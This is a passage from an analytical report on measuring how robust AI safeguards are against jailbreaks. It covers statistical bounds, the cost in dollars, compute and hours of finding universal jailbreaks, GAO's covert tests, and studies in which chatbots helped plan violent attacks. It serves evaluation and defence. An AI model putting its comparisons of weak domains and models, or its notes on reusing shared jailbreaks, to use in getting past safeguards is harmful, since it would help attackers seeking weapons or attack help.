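(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3.0. After 300 clean trials the upper bound is 1%, because a safeguard that failed 1% of the time would still pass all 300 about one time in twenty. Ruling out a failure rate above one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 clean trials, or 10,000 hours of work at twenty minutes per trial.

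Human red teams seldom come close to that many attempts on any one question. UK AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* explains that expert red-teaming covers fewer areas than automated tests and that testers usually try each scenario only once. The approximation 3/n is too rough for a single attempt, but the exact formula gives an upper bound of 95%, so one failed attack rules out almost nothing about that scenario. Pooling the scenarios gives a larger n, but the bound then applies to the average across them, and an attacker can choose the one where the safeguard is weakest.

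The attempts also have to be independent. If thirty testers each try ten variations on one idea, and a tester's ten attempts tend to succeed or fail together, the run counts as closer to 30 independent trials than 300. The upper bound is then nearly 10%. Missed failures raise the bound too. The automated judge in the MLCommons benchmark missed about one unsafe answer in six. With a judge like that, 300 trials with no detected failures would still be consistent with a failure rate of 1.2%.

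A more basic limitation is that the bound covers only the kind of attempt the testers sampled. If one in every thousand attempts by a group of testers uses a method that always works, and the rest never work, a run of 300 attempts will have no successes 74% of the time. The conclusion that fewer than 1% of such attempts succeed would be correct, since the true figure is 0.1%. But R, the measure of robustness against the best available attack, is zero for anyone who knows the method.

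Contest data suggest that the source of the attempts matters a great deal. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* describes a contest in which more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to hijack AI agents built on 13 models. They succeeded at least once against every model. Attacks that worked on the more robust models were particularly likely to work on the weaker ones, but the reverse did not hold. An auditor who collected attempts against a weak model and found that none worked on a strong one could calculate a valid bound, but it would be of very little use for predicting how the strong model would fare against its real attackers.

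Contest rules narrow the sample further. Gray Swan bars participants from using automated tools and from sharing jailbreaks before it awards the prizes. These rules make sense for a fair competition, but real attackers can automate their work and copy each other.

A clean run still has some value, which depends on how good the testers are at finding weaknesses. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* states that the institute found vulnerabilities in every system it tested, so it is reasonable to start by assuming a weakness exists. Suppose 95% of safeguards have a serious weakness. If a team that finds such weaknesses 90% of the time reports nothing, the chance that one is there falls to 66%. If the team finds them only 20% of the time, the chance falls only to 94%. Auditors could estimate a team's detection rate by having it attack systems with known weaknesses, and that rate would often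 be more informative than the number of hours spent testing.

### Statistics for testers who change course

Good red-teamers choose each attempt in light of the last, and they stop when they have found enough or run out of time. The 3/n formula assumes they do neither. Ordinary significance tests don't allow for this either, so an auditor who checks the result after every case and stops as soon as it looks significant will eventually report a fault in a sound system.

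*Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* offers a method whose conclusions hold no matter when the auditor stops. It defines a failure mode as a group of inputs that makes up at least a stated share of all inputs (5% in the paper's experiments) and on which the system's average score is below a stated threshold. The method tests two competing hypotheses.

The hypothesis about the model is that it has no failure mode, and evidence against this shows that the system isn't robust. The hypothesis about the auditor is that their strategy will settle on a failure mode within a budget of m cases. Evidence against this second hypothesis shows that the system has passed this particular audit.

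In both tests, the auditor starts with one unit of imaginary money and bets against a hypothesis on each case. If the hypothesis is true, no bet favors the auditor, and the chance of ever reaching 20 units is at most 5%, no matter how the auditor chooses the cases. Reaching 20 units is therefore good evidence that the hypothesis is false.

For example, a system is supposed to answer at least 85% of questions correctly in every group, and the auditor bets that it answers only 60% correctly in one of them. Each wrong answer multiplies the auditor's money by 0.40/0.15, or about 2.67. Each right answer multiplies it by 0.60/0.85, or about 0.71. After five wrong answers and five right ones, the auditor has 23.6 units, so ten cases are enough to conclude that the system has a failure mode.

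A pass takes longer to detect than a failure. The paper proves that before the m-th case, no valid test can detect a pass more often than its permitted error rate, because an auditor who has found nothing so far may still find something. Running both tests together doesn't raise the overall error rate, since the two hypotheses can't both be true.

A pass certifies that the system is robust in general only if we also assume that the auditor's strategy will eventually find a failure mode if one exists, which the paper calls asymptotic consistency. Even then, a pass is equivalent to robustness only as the budget grows without limit. Weak auditors do not meet this assumption. In the experiments, auditors who fixed their sampling plan in advance often passed systems in which the researchers had planted a fault.

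The method is good at finding weaknesses that an average hides. The researchers applied it to an AI tool that extracts social information from clinical notes. The tool agreed with human annotators 88% of the time, above the 83% threshold, but its accuracy in the 28 categories ranged from 58% to 100%. An adaptive auditor that had no information about the categories still sampled the weak ones most.

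It would need considerable adaptation before an auditor could use it to certify a weapons safeguard. A jailbreak may work on far less than 5% of all inputs, so a system could satisfy the model's hypothesis and still fail every time against someone who knew the jailbreak. An auditor could calculate the percentage over attack attempts instead of ordinary inputs, but would then have to justify the mix of attacks, which brings back the sampling problem. The paper also tested only automated auditors looking for ordinary errors.

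### How red-teaming mixes presence with robustness

A red team can spend weeks on a system and mostly establish that its safeguards are present. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (2025) describes the main aim of current practice as coverage, which means seeing the whole range of harms a system could cause. With limited hours, a team that pursues coverage will test many subjects briefly. If the model refuses a few requests on each of 200 subjects, the team has good evidence that safeguards are present on all 200, but it may not have tried hard to defeat them on any. Scoring often has the same effect. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) point out that most jailbreak studies treat refusing a harmful request as equivalent to safety.

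Red-teaming findings can concern either the presence of a safeguard or its robustness. UK AISI's work with OpenAI produced more than a dozen vulnerability reports. Some described problems in the product's configuration that let malicious content in or out without triggering moderation, so the safeguard was absent in those places. Others described universal jailbreaks that defeated a monitor while it was running, so the safeguard was present but not robust. OpenAI could fix the first kind by changing the configuration, while the second kind led it to improve the monitors. A total count of reports or fixes doesn't show how many were of each kind.

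Patching is the most common way to turn an answer about presence into a claim about robustness. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI stated that it would reproduce, mitigate and retest reported jailbreaks "so that gaps are addressed". Every responsible developer should do this, but the retest is a fixed test, and passing it shows only that the patch is present and works on the reported attack. Suppose 40 methods defeat a safeguard, and testers find 8 of them. After the company patches those 8, the safeguard passes the retest, but attackers can still use the other 32.

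OpenAI cites such retests as evidence that GPT-6 Astra is robust. It also cites its automated red-teaming, which is much better evidence. The report should also cover a patch's side effects. Anthropic says the classifier it trained to block the Amazon researchers' technique also flags more harmless requests during routine coding.

Sometimes testers can't confirm that a patch is in place. UK AISI's experts found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied. According to The Decoder, this took six hours of work. OpenAI updated the safeguards, but Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reported that a configuration problem prevented the institute from verifying the final version. Nobody outside OpenAI could measure how well the safeguards resisted attack until someone had established which ones were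 running.

Critics have objected for years that calling an exercise "red-teaming" reassures people more than the work justifies. Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024), in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, found no consensus on its scope, structure or criteria. Exercises differed in their threat model, if they had one, in the testers' resources and in what the testers disclosed. The researchers consider red-teaming valuable but argue that using it to answer every regulatory concern "verges on security theater". *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical problem* (2024) adds that red-teaming eases the fears of the public, governments and investors. These objections apply mainly to clean results. A verified break, such as CAISI's, gives a developer something definite to repair, whatever the motives behind the exercise.

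### Comparing success rates

Success rates from different exercises may not be comparable, even though they are all percentages. Chouldechova and colleagues describe a published comparison in which a new attack succeeded on 89% of harmful requests and an older one on 31%. The older attack had one try per request, while the new one had 392, of which only the most promising answer counted. With that many independent tries, even a method that works 1% of the time will succeed at least once in 98% of cases.

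Chouldechova and colleagues sent Llama 2 7B each of 160 plain requests 50 times to see how much repetition alone can achieve. For 83% of the requests, their judge counted at least one answer as a success. An earlier evaluation of 17 attack methods also counted the best of about 50 tries, and its most successful method scored 88% on the same model. The judges differed slightly, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but many of the other methods did worse than repetition.

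The goals can differ as much as the attackers. That evaluation concluded that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were especially vulnerable to requests for forbidden political activity, with success rates above 80%. Chouldechova and colleagues read the ten requests in the category and found that answering would clearly break OpenAI's policy in only one case. Seven were borderline and two were clearly acceptable. A model that answered the acceptable requests was behaving correctly, but the evaluation counted its answers as successful attacks.

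Judge errors, which can distort the resilience gap, can also create a difference between systems tested with the same goals and number of tries. If α is the true success rate, the expected measured rate is

measured rate = (share of real successes the judge catches × α) + (share of failures it wrongly counts as successes × (1 − α)).

Suppose attackers defeat each of two systems half the time. On the first, the judge catches 76% of real successes and wrongly counts 16% of failures as successes, which gives a measured success rate of 46%. On the second, those shares are 90% and 30%, and the measured rate is 60%. The judge is 80% accurate on both systems, so its overall accuracy wouldn't reveal that its errors differ between them. Chouldechova and colleagues recommend reporting the judge's errors separately for each system and attack method.

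Contest results can be misread in the same way. In a spring 2025 contest on AI agents, Gray Swan (2025) counted 62,000 successful attacks in 1.8 million attempts, or 3.4%. The rate in the November 2026 contest was 2.8%. This drop doesn't show that models became safer, because the models, the forbidden behaviours and the participants had all changed.

Comparisons within one contest are fairer. In November the same rules applied to every model, and participants didn't know which model they were attacking. Attack success rates ranged from 0.3% for GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% for Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, which therefore probably reflects a real difference in robustness. But Gray Swan counts each message as an attempt, so an attack that took ten messages and worked every time would appear as a 10% success rate.

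## Measuring how much effort it takes to break a safeguard

UK AISI has found a universal jailbreak for every system it has tested, so with unlimited time its experts would bring R close to zero for all of them. That result alone doesn't show whether an expert needs ten minutes or a whole day to break a particular chatbot. Security engineers address this problem by measuring the work factor, the computing effort an attacker needs to break a system. *Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) applies this measure to language models and argues that developers should aim to make attacks require more computing effort than realistic attackers can manage, rather than aim for perfect robustness.

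The calculation reverses the one for R. Instead of fixing a budget b and reporting how often the attacker fails, the tester picks a success probability q and looks for the smallest budget at which the attacker reaches it:

effort(T, q) = the smallest b for which 1 − R(T, b) ≥ q.

If the effort for q = 0.5 is $10,000, an attacker who spends less will fail more often than not. That cost might deter a teenager but not a funded group. Testers who don't know the cheapest attack will overstate the effort, for the same reason that they also overstate R.

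### Repeated attempts

The simplest unit of effort is one attempt. If each attempt succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

P(k) = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

An attack that works 1% of the time has an even chance of succeeding within 69 attempts and an 87% chance within 200.

Gray Swan publishes single-attempt rates for 54 models under jailbreak attacks aimed at getting help with chemical or biological weapons. The attacks are either single messages or conversations. The last two columns below apply the formula to its results for three models from November 2026.

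| Model and type of weapon | Success in one attempt | Success within 20 attempts | Attempts for an even chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra, chemical | 1.4% | 25% | 50 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, biological | 2.9% | 44% | 24 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol, chemical | 2.3% | 37% | 30 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol, biological | 3.3% | 49% | 21 |
| Gemini 4 Neon, chemical | 5.7% | 69% | 12 |
| Gemini 4 Neon, biological | 6.2% | 72% | 11 |

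A rate of 1.4% is less safe than it sounds, because an attacker might make 50 attempts in an afternoon. The differences between models still matter, since an attacker seeking help with chemical weapons would need about four times as many attempts against Astra as against Neon.

Real attempts are unlikely to be independent, though. An average success rate of 1.4% could mean that every attack has a 1.4% chance of working, or that 1.4% of attacks always work and the rest never do. Someone who picks an attack at random and repeats it 200 times would succeed 94% of the time in the first case and 1.4% of the time in the second. Any such variation between attacks makes repeating one attack less likely to succeed than the formula predicts. Learning from earlier replies has the opposite effect, as in the contests where attackers who could see those replies won and those who couldn't did not.

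The probability can also change from one day to the next. SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) describes repeated tests in which the same model responded differently to the same prompts on different days. Most models' scores were flat between early October and early November, but one Anthropic model went from answering about 37% of harmless biology questions to 57%. A single-attempt rate should therefore be reported with the date of the test.

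The formula also assumes that nobody stops the attacker. Suppose each failed attempt has a probability d of getting the account banned. The chance of succeeding before the ban is then

p / (p + (1 − p)d).

If each attempt has a 1% chance of succeeding and a 5% chance of getting the account banned, an attacker has about a 17% chance of succeeding before being banned. Without bans, a persistent attacker would eventually succeed. With them, the attacker would need about six accounts on average, and if opening an account requires proof of identity, getting six may be harder than writing the prompts. Tests run with account bans switched off don't measure this difficulty. They are better suited to open-weight models, since anyone who downloads one has no account to lose.

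### Cost per success

Success rates are hard to compare when attack methods get different numbers of attempts, so *Fair ASR* (2026) gives every method the same number of calls to the target.

Another approach is to calculate the expected effort per successful jailbreak, which *TRACE* (2026) defines as the average budget used per request divided by the success rate. If an attacker uses 20 queries per request and succeeds on 40% of requests, each success takes 50 queries on average. The paper then divides this figure by the equivalent figure for the same model without the defence. If the undefended model takes 5 queries per success, the defence increases the effort tenfold.

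This ratio is easy to interpret, but an average of 50 queries can hide a request that takes only two. *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026) uses a score that loses more information. It gives successes less weight the more queries they took, then averages over all requests. A system that fails immediately on a few requests could therefore get the same score as one that fails on many requests after more queries, and an auditor would want to distinguish the two.

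### Expert hours

UK AISI measures how long its experts take to find a universal jailbreak that yields answers nearly as accurate as those of a similar model without safeguards. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 compared two leading systems released six months apart. Breaking the first took ten minutes because a publicly known attack still worked. Breaking the second took more than seven hours, about 40 times as long, and required a new attack. Both tests concerned biological misuse, one of the most heavily defended subjects.

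In a talk that month, *State of Jailbreaks*, the institute's Xander Davies (2025) reported that one model took about five hours to break for biological misuse and about ten minutes for other harmful requests. Recent models from different companies took from about 30 minutes to five hours. UK AISI also found that some harmful requests needed no jailbreak, even in subjects where the safeguards were otherwise working.

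More capable models were not much harder to break. In data from a contest that UK AISI ran with Gray Swan, scores on a science benchmark explained only about a tenth of the variation in robustness (R² = 0.097). Davies attributes the improvement in robustness mainly to companies' investment in defences, such as separate classifiers and additional training. An auditor therefore can't assume that a newer, more capable model is at least as robust as its predecessor.

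UK AISI later needed six hours to break GPT-5.5's cyber safeguards. That is a long time for a subject other than biology by the standards of late 2025, but one exercise is weak evidence of a trend.

Davies calls time "a pretty rough metric", and luck is part of the reason. Suppose each figure comes from one exercise, and a jailbreak is equally likely to turn up in any hour of work. The times needed to break two equally strong systems would then differ by a factor of 40 or more about 5% of the time, and by a factor of ten or more about 18% of the time. The 40-fold improvement is therefore unlikely to be due to chance, but the tenfold difference between companies could be.

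Davies says his team has developed more sophisticated attacks whenever defenders have made progress. A safeguard that takes today's team seven hours to break may therefore be stronger than one that would have taken it seven hours two years earlier. UK AISI also expects a novice to take far longer than its experts did.

Computing power can also replace expert time. In February 2026, UK AISI announced an automated way to generate universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. A figure in hours means little unless the tester also reports how much of the work ran unattended and what it cost.

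### The price of a universal jailbreak

FAR.AI, a non-profit research organisation, measures effort in dollars. In July 2026 it launched a leaderboard showing how much it costs to find a universal jailbreak for the main model of each of four companies. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) count a jailbreak as universal if it gets harmful help on at least 75% of the requests in at least one of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological/nuclear, explosives, and cyber.

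The team assembled 67 building blocks for jailbreaks, mostly adapted from public sources, which can be combined in more than 100 million ways. It tested 1,000 random combinations and 500 that an experienced red-teamer put together. To save money, it first tried each combination on eight requests per domain. If a combination worked on at least half of them, the team tried it on 24 others, and if it again worked on at least half, on the full set of 72 requests per domain.

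| Model | Universal jailbreaks in 1,000 random combinations | In 500 expert combinations | Spending per jailbreak found by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | None found |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | None found |

The expert set was half the size of the random one, so comparing raw counts understates the difference the expert made. The share of combinations that were universal rose from 6.3% with random search to 77% with expert guidance for Grok, and from 1.8% to 46% for Gemini. Random search and the expert combinations did best in the same domains, so expert guidance did not expose different weak points.

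The team also sent all 360 requests without a jailbreak, ten times each, and counted a request as answered if any of the ten replies gave harmful help. Claude answered none, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini one each, and Grok 15. A refusal benchmark would have rated Gemini and GPT-5.6 Sol equal, although the team found hundreds of universal jailbreaks for one and none for the other. Jiang and colleagues had to alter models deliberately to produce a difference like this, whereas these were two commercial products in ordinary use. Attackers also gained little by simply repeating a request. If each attempt had a 1% chance of working, ten attempts would have produced answers to about 34 of the 360 requests.

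None of the four models had a universal jailbreak in biology, so *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI's announcement, is wrong to describe the $58 attack on Grok as working in every domain tested. Biology was also where the companies' interfaces most often blocked plain requests before the model produced anything. Google's interface blocked at least 97% of plain biology requests to Gemini but almost none in the other four domains, and Gemini had a universal jailbreak in each of those four. An outer filter may explain the difference, but it can't be the only effective defence, because GPT-5.6 Sol had no universal jailbreak in chemistry even though OpenAI's interface blocked hardly any plain requests there.

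### What the dollar figures mean

The $58 and $278 are averages. FAR.AI divided its spending on the random search by the number of jailbreaks it found, which implies that it spent about $3,700 on Grok and $5,000 on Gemini. A real attacker needs only one jailbreak and would stop after finding it. Timm and colleagues therefore also modelled an attacker who tests combinations in random order, tries each on eight requests, and confirms the promising ones on about a hundred. In outline,

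cost ≈ price per query × queries per combination × combinations tried before one is confirmed.

For example, if one combination in ten passes the first check, the attacker uses an average of 8 + 0.1 × 95 = 17.5 queries per combination. If one combination in 50 is confirmed, finding it takes 875 queries, or $175 at 20 cents each. The published estimate also rises when the successful jailbreaks are near-copies, because it counts ten versions of one idea as fewer than ten separate weaknesses.

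By this method, a universal jailbreak costs between $102 and $206 for Grok and between $307 and $581 for Gemini, depending on the domain. An attacker who skipped the quick check would pay $719 to $954 for Grok and $1,900 to $6,200 for Gemini. The choice of method can also reverse the order of the domains. FAR.AI announced a figure of $24 for Grok in the cyber domain, which it called the model's weakest, but in the modelled estimate cyber is the most expensive of the four domains in which Grok failed. The order of the models was much more stable, with Grok cheapest to jailbreak and Gemini next under every setting the team tried.

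For Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, the estimate is a lower bound of about $14,200, based on the same reasoning as the 3/n bound for a clean run. If a universal jailbreak exists among combinations of this kind, Timm and colleagues are 95% confident that finding it by this method would cost at least that much. The bound is the same wherever they found no universal jailbreak, including for Grok in biology, so it can't be used to rank those systems. A larger search that also found none would have raised the bound.

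FAR.AI says the prices differ by more than a hundredfold. That holds for the modelled estimates, where $14,200 is about 139 times Grok's $102 for chemistry. But Grok's own prices for chemistry and biology differ by nearly as much, which a single price per model would hide.

Scoring errors probably made the weak models look somewhat stronger than they were. On 600 answers labeled by humans, the automated judges wrongly counted 2.3% of failed attempts as jailbreaks but missed 23.6% of real jailbreaks. The team didn't check whether the harmful answers were accurate, so a jailbreak that reliably produced confident but wrong answers could also count as a success. Its cost model also leaves out banned accounts.

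### What passing FAR.AI's test proves

Timm and colleagues excluded attacks that adapt to the target by searching for what works against it, because these cost too much to run at this scale. They acknowledge that such attacks can be particularly effective against the most robust systems. An attacker who adapts might therefore spend less than the $14,200, and the test does not estimate how much less.

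UK AISI found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5, and OpenAI then updated the safeguards. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak in its own test, though the two teams may not have attacked the same defences. Even so, FAR.AI's result is what one would expect from a safeguard that handles known attacks well but can still fail against experts who look for new ones.

FAR.AI builds these limits into its Minimal Standard for Safeguards. The standard says that no listed type of jailbreak that is already known or easy to find should reliably get usable help with the most dangerous weapons or with cyberattacks. Passing doesn't certify that a model is secure, but failing is informative because the attacks are accessible and other companies already run defences that stop them. Grok and Gemini failed against attacks that two competitors had withstood, so their developers can't reasonably argue that the test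 was impossible to pass.

A published standard could also encourage developers to train against its list. FAR.AI gave the companies an unredacted version of the report so that they could fix the weaknesses. A model that passes next time might be more robust in general, or it might only have learned to resist these 67 building blocks. FAR.AI plans to revise the list as attacks change, and the revised version would be a better test if developers hadn't seen it.

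### Computing as the unit

Measuring effort in attempts, hours or dollars makes the result depend on circumstances that have little to do with the safeguard, such as what a company charges per query. Ehghaghi and colleagues instead count the arithmetic operations an attack uses. They plot the share of attacks that succeed against the computing used, and find the amount at which half have succeeded. They tested small open-weight models with three attacks, allowing up to ten queries per request.

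The results for three sizes of the Qwen 2.5 model show why the choice of attack matters. Compute is measured in trillions of operations per request.

| Parameters | Expensive attack: computing for 50% success | Success within ten queries | Cheap attack: computing for 50% success | Success within ten queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 20.0 | 99% | 8.2 | 99% |
| 3 billion | 173.7 | 81% | 13.4 | 98% |
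| 7 billion | 399.7 | 73% | 22.8 | 94% |

The expensive attack costs 20 times as much on the largest model as on the smallest, but the cheaper attack costs only 2.8 times as much. A tester who ran only the expensive attack would greatly overstate how much harder larger models are to break.

More training didn't always make a model harder to break. For the Tulu 3 models, the low-compute attack needed 52.4 trillion operations to reach 50% success after the first stage of post-training, 40.9 trillion after the second and 25.7 trillion after the third. Developers normally release the model from the last stage, so testing an earlier one could overstate the released model's robustness. A version of Qwen3 4B with extra safety training took somewhat more compute to break with two of the attacks, but the third attack reached 50% success against this version and never did against the original. The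 compute needed to break the safety-trained version also varied about fivefold between kinds of harm, with harassment needing the most and cybercrime the least.

All of these attacks need little computation in absolute terms. The most computationally demanding one took between 3 and 10 hours on one graphics processor for 200 requests, or one to three minutes per request. None of the models was robust against anyone who could rent such a chip. The measure is more useful for comparing attacks and versions of a model than for deciding whether a product is safe. It also leaves out the skill an attacker needs and the risk of being banned. None of the three attacks was tailored to a particular defence, and Ehghaghi and colleagues expect that tailored attacks would lower the estimates of robustness.

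Attackers may also be able to do most of the work on a different model from the one they target. Attacks developed on the 0.5-billion-parameter model succeeded 15% of the time against a different model with 8 billion parameters, and using more compute hardly raised that rate. Even a modest success rate may be useful to attackers, because searching on a small model takes little compute and the larger model's owner can't detect it.

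### When attackers share what they find

All of these figures measure the cost of finding an attack, but only the first person has to pay it. If finding a jailbreak costs F, using it costs u, and N people share it, each pays

F/N + u.

If 1,000 people split the cost of a $14,200 search, each pays $14.20. If one person pays for the search and posts the result, everyone else pays only u, which may be no more than the price of a few queries.

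In *Security Stress Test* (2026), FAR.AI reported that a public jailbreak made for an earlier DeepSeek model worked unchanged on DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Low-skill attackers succeeded 98% to 100% of the time in every domain tested. They needed essentially no effort to find the jailbreak, however much effort it took the person who first found it.

An auditor should report the effort needed to find an attack separately from the effort needed to use it. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* (Ferreira, 2026) describes a Frontier Model Forum proposal that covers the effort needed to use an attack. Its criteria resemble those of Anthropic's draft scale and include how easy a jailbreak is to deploy. An attack could take a great deal of effort to find and still get the worst grade for ease of deployment.

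A company that hosts its own model can block an attack that has been shared, so attackers have to find a new one. How much protection the effort of finding an attack provides then depends on how quickly the company notices it. Timm and colleagues expected exact copies of public jailbreaks to work poorly because companies block them, so they adapted the underlying ideas instead. Blocking a particular prompt may therefore add only the effort of reworking its idea. Companies can't block even a particular prompt on an open-weight model that people have already downloaded.

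Attackers can also switch to another model. For help that all four models in FAR.AI's test could give, an attacker would need only the effort it takes to break Grok and would never have to break Claude. A government trying to prevent the harm has to account for this, though a company auditing its own product can reasonably ignore it. UK AISI sees delay as the main value of strong safeguards on the most capable systems, because other developers will eventually reach the same capabilities more cheaply. Until then, an attacker who needs the strongest model has to put in the effort to break that model's safeguards.

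## Covert tests and public failures of deployed systems

When UK AISI tested ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, OpenAI helped the testers and switched off account bans. That was sensible for finding weaknesses, but it couldn't show how the finished product responds to a stranger with an ordinary account. In spring 2026 the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, used ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok as a stranger would, without telling the companies. It released the results in November as *Covert Testing Used Common Platforms to Create Viable Attack Plans* (2026).

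### How GAO tested four chatbots

GAO consulted experts and chose two scenarios: an explosive device meant to cause mass casualties and an attack on the electrical grid meant to cause economic harm. Bot Mutiny's *GAO Says ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok Each Produced Feasible Attack Plans* (2026) explains that GAO took the four most used platforms as of April 2026 and randomly assigned each one to a scenario. GAO labelled the platforms A to D, so readers can't tell which one gave which answers.

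*AI Safety Can Be Lied To* (Brinsa, 2026), a commentary on the report, describes the procedure in more detail. The investigators posed as ordinary people with limited knowledge of AI. They started on free accounts and later paid for ordinary subscriptions to three of the services to get higher usage limits. Their first prompts came from published work by the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the research organisation MITRE and academics. These prompts failed on all four platforms. The investigators then improvised, basing each new message on the system's previous answers. They would end a test when a platform gave information that looked feasible, or after 24 working hours if it gave none. Every platform gave such information in less than 12 hours.

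GAO in effect ran a fixed test and then an adaptive one on the same products, with opposite results. An auditor who stopped after the prewritten prompts would have reported four passes. GAO described the techniques that worked as common but did not publish them. The investigators posed as novices, but they had a clear goal and hours to spend on it. The result is therefore better evidence about determined amateurs than about people who give up after ten minutes.

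Four successes in four tests prove that R was below 1 for each product, but they are only weak evidence of the success rate. If every test had the same chance s of succeeding, all four would succeed with probability s⁴, which is at least 5% whenever s is above 0.47. The result therefore rules out only success rates below about 47% at the 95% level. GAO tested each platform once, so for any one platform the result rules out only rates below 5%.

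### Whether the plans would have worked

Most jailbreak studies use a language model to judge whether an answer is harmful. GAO's investigators consulted a bomb squad commander and a specialist from an association of electric companies. They also located the materials that the chatbots had suggested, checked whether buying them would trigger a report to the authorities, and visited suggested locations. They didn't build anything or carry out any attacks. GAO acknowledges that it couldn't verify every step, partly for safety reasons. It called information viable if a person could probably carry out a plan based on it, which doesn't mean that the attack would succeed.

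GAO also acknowledges that the information was not new. It says the platforms turned this information into a plan within hours instead of weeks or months. That may be true, but GAO did not give similar investigators the same goal and a search engine instead of a chatbot, so it measured how long the work took with a chatbot, not how much time the chatbot saved. The missing comparison limits what the tests can show about added danger. It matters less for judging the safeguards, which failed to withhold the kind of help the companies had built them to withhold.

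### What the safeguards did, and how the companies counted

The safeguards on all four platforms acted at some point, by refusing, removing information or suspending an account. According to Brinsa, one company suspended the covert account after testing ended. Two others deleted parts of the chat history the day after, and GAO couldn't tell whether a safeguard or an error was responsible. Suspending an account may stop a user's next plan, but it comes too late to stop the first if the user already has all the useful answers.

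FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026) reports that one company gave GAO a breakdown of responses to more than 300 prompts. About a third were harmless answers, a third were refusals, and a third were redirections towards something less harmful. This breakdown leaves almost no room for harmful answers, yet the investigators had obtained the ones they wanted. OpenAI told GAO that it had reviewed 325 ChatGPT responses and found three that fell short of its current policy.

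OpenAI counted more than 99% of the responses as acceptable. That count and GAO's finding can both be accurate, because three bad answers may be enough for a plan, and individually acceptable answers may add up to unacceptable help. OpenAI and GAO may also disagree about what counts as harmful help, and outsiders can't settle that without the transcripts. But an attacker who keeps going for hours is trying to complete a task, so the share of acceptable responses is the wrong measure of how well the safeguards held.

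All four companies said their products had improved since the tests. They generally pointed to their existing policies and noted that models make mistakes and that the technology can't stop every malicious use. Anthropic told GAO that it layers its safeguards because it assumes any single one can fail. It also disputed the comparison between models. The tests don't justify a ranking, since each platform faced one scenario once, and the two scenarios may not have been equally difficult.

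### When ordinary conversation is enough

GAO's investigators had to work to get past the safeguards, but testers in an earlier study mostly didn't. The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a non-profit watchdog, worked with CNN to test ten popular chatbots in November and December 2025. The researchers posed as 13-year-old boys in 18 scenarios that included school shootings, political assassinations and attacks on synagogues. According to Gizmodo, they first sent two messages that showed violent intent and then two that asked for help. The study covered 720 responses.

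Engadget's *Most AI chatbots will help users plan violent attacks, study finds* reports that the chatbots gave actionable help about 75% of the time and discouraged violence in only 12% of cases. Results varied widely by product. Perplexity helped in every response and Meta AI in 97%, while Claude discouraged the user 76% of the time. Snapchat's My AI also refused more often than not. The Irish Examiner's *‘Happy (and safe) shooting!’* reports that ChatGPT helped in 61% of cases.

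This was a failure of presence at the level where a safeguard has to act on plain requests. The testers had said what they wanted the help for, and the age they gave should have made a chatbot more careful. The companies had written rules against giving such help. Meta's policies prohibit its AI from facilitating violent acts, and OpenAI's published specification for ChatGPT requires it to refuse to facilitate illicit behaviour. A tester with a chat window can't tell where the failure arose between policy and product. One plausible explanation is that many of the requests, such as one for a map, are harmless without the messages before them, so a safeguard that examines each message separately would let them through. Meta's reply suggests something similar, since the company said it was improving its AI's ability to understand intent when the prompts themselves look benign.

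OpenAI called the methods "flawed and misleading" and said it had since updated its model to improve detection and refusals. Google replied that the tests had used an older model that no longer powered Gemini. It also argued that Gemini had given no actionable information that a person couldn't find in a library or on the open web, according to the wire story *‘Happy (and safe) shooting!’* on LexisNexis.

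These objections have some force. A campus map is public, so counting it as actionable help overstates the danger more than counting instructions for building a weapon would. The sample is also small. If the researchers divided the 720 responses evenly, each chatbot gave 72, and the 95% confidence interval for ChatGPT's 61% runs from about 50% to 72%. It should be wider, because answers in the same conversation aren't independent. Gizmodo also considered the study limited in scope and statistical rigour. But sampling error can't explain a rate of 97% or 100%, and a map being public doesn't justify offering it to someone who has just talked about attacking a school. The objections weaken the study as a measure of danger more than as evidence that safeguards didn't act.

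Claude's results in the two exercises illustrate why one can't substitute for the other. Claude discouraged would-be attackers more reliably than any other chatbot in the CCDH study, but GAO still got past its safeguards within 12 hours. The exercises used different requests and may have tested different versions of Claude. In July, FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 below about $14,000. This doesn't contradict GAO's result, because GAO needed only one plan and probably tested an earlier model.

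### A known weakness in a new model

In May 2026, the open-weight Chinese model DeepSeek-V4-Pro blocked every plain request FAR.AI sent it about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks and terrorism. FAR.AI then tried three attacks through DeepSeek's official interface. They nearly always worked, so the resilience gap was close to its maximum. *Security Stress Test* also reports that the jailbroken model kept nearly all of its ability in biology, chemistry and coding, so the attacks didn't just produce fluent nonsense.

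One of the three jailbreaks was the public one for the previous model, DeepSeek-V3.2, reused unchanged. It took about 15 minutes of effort, and the other two took FAR.AI about 45 and 150 minutes. DeepSeek could have found the first weakness before release, without an adaptive attacker, by replaying a prompt already shared on social media.

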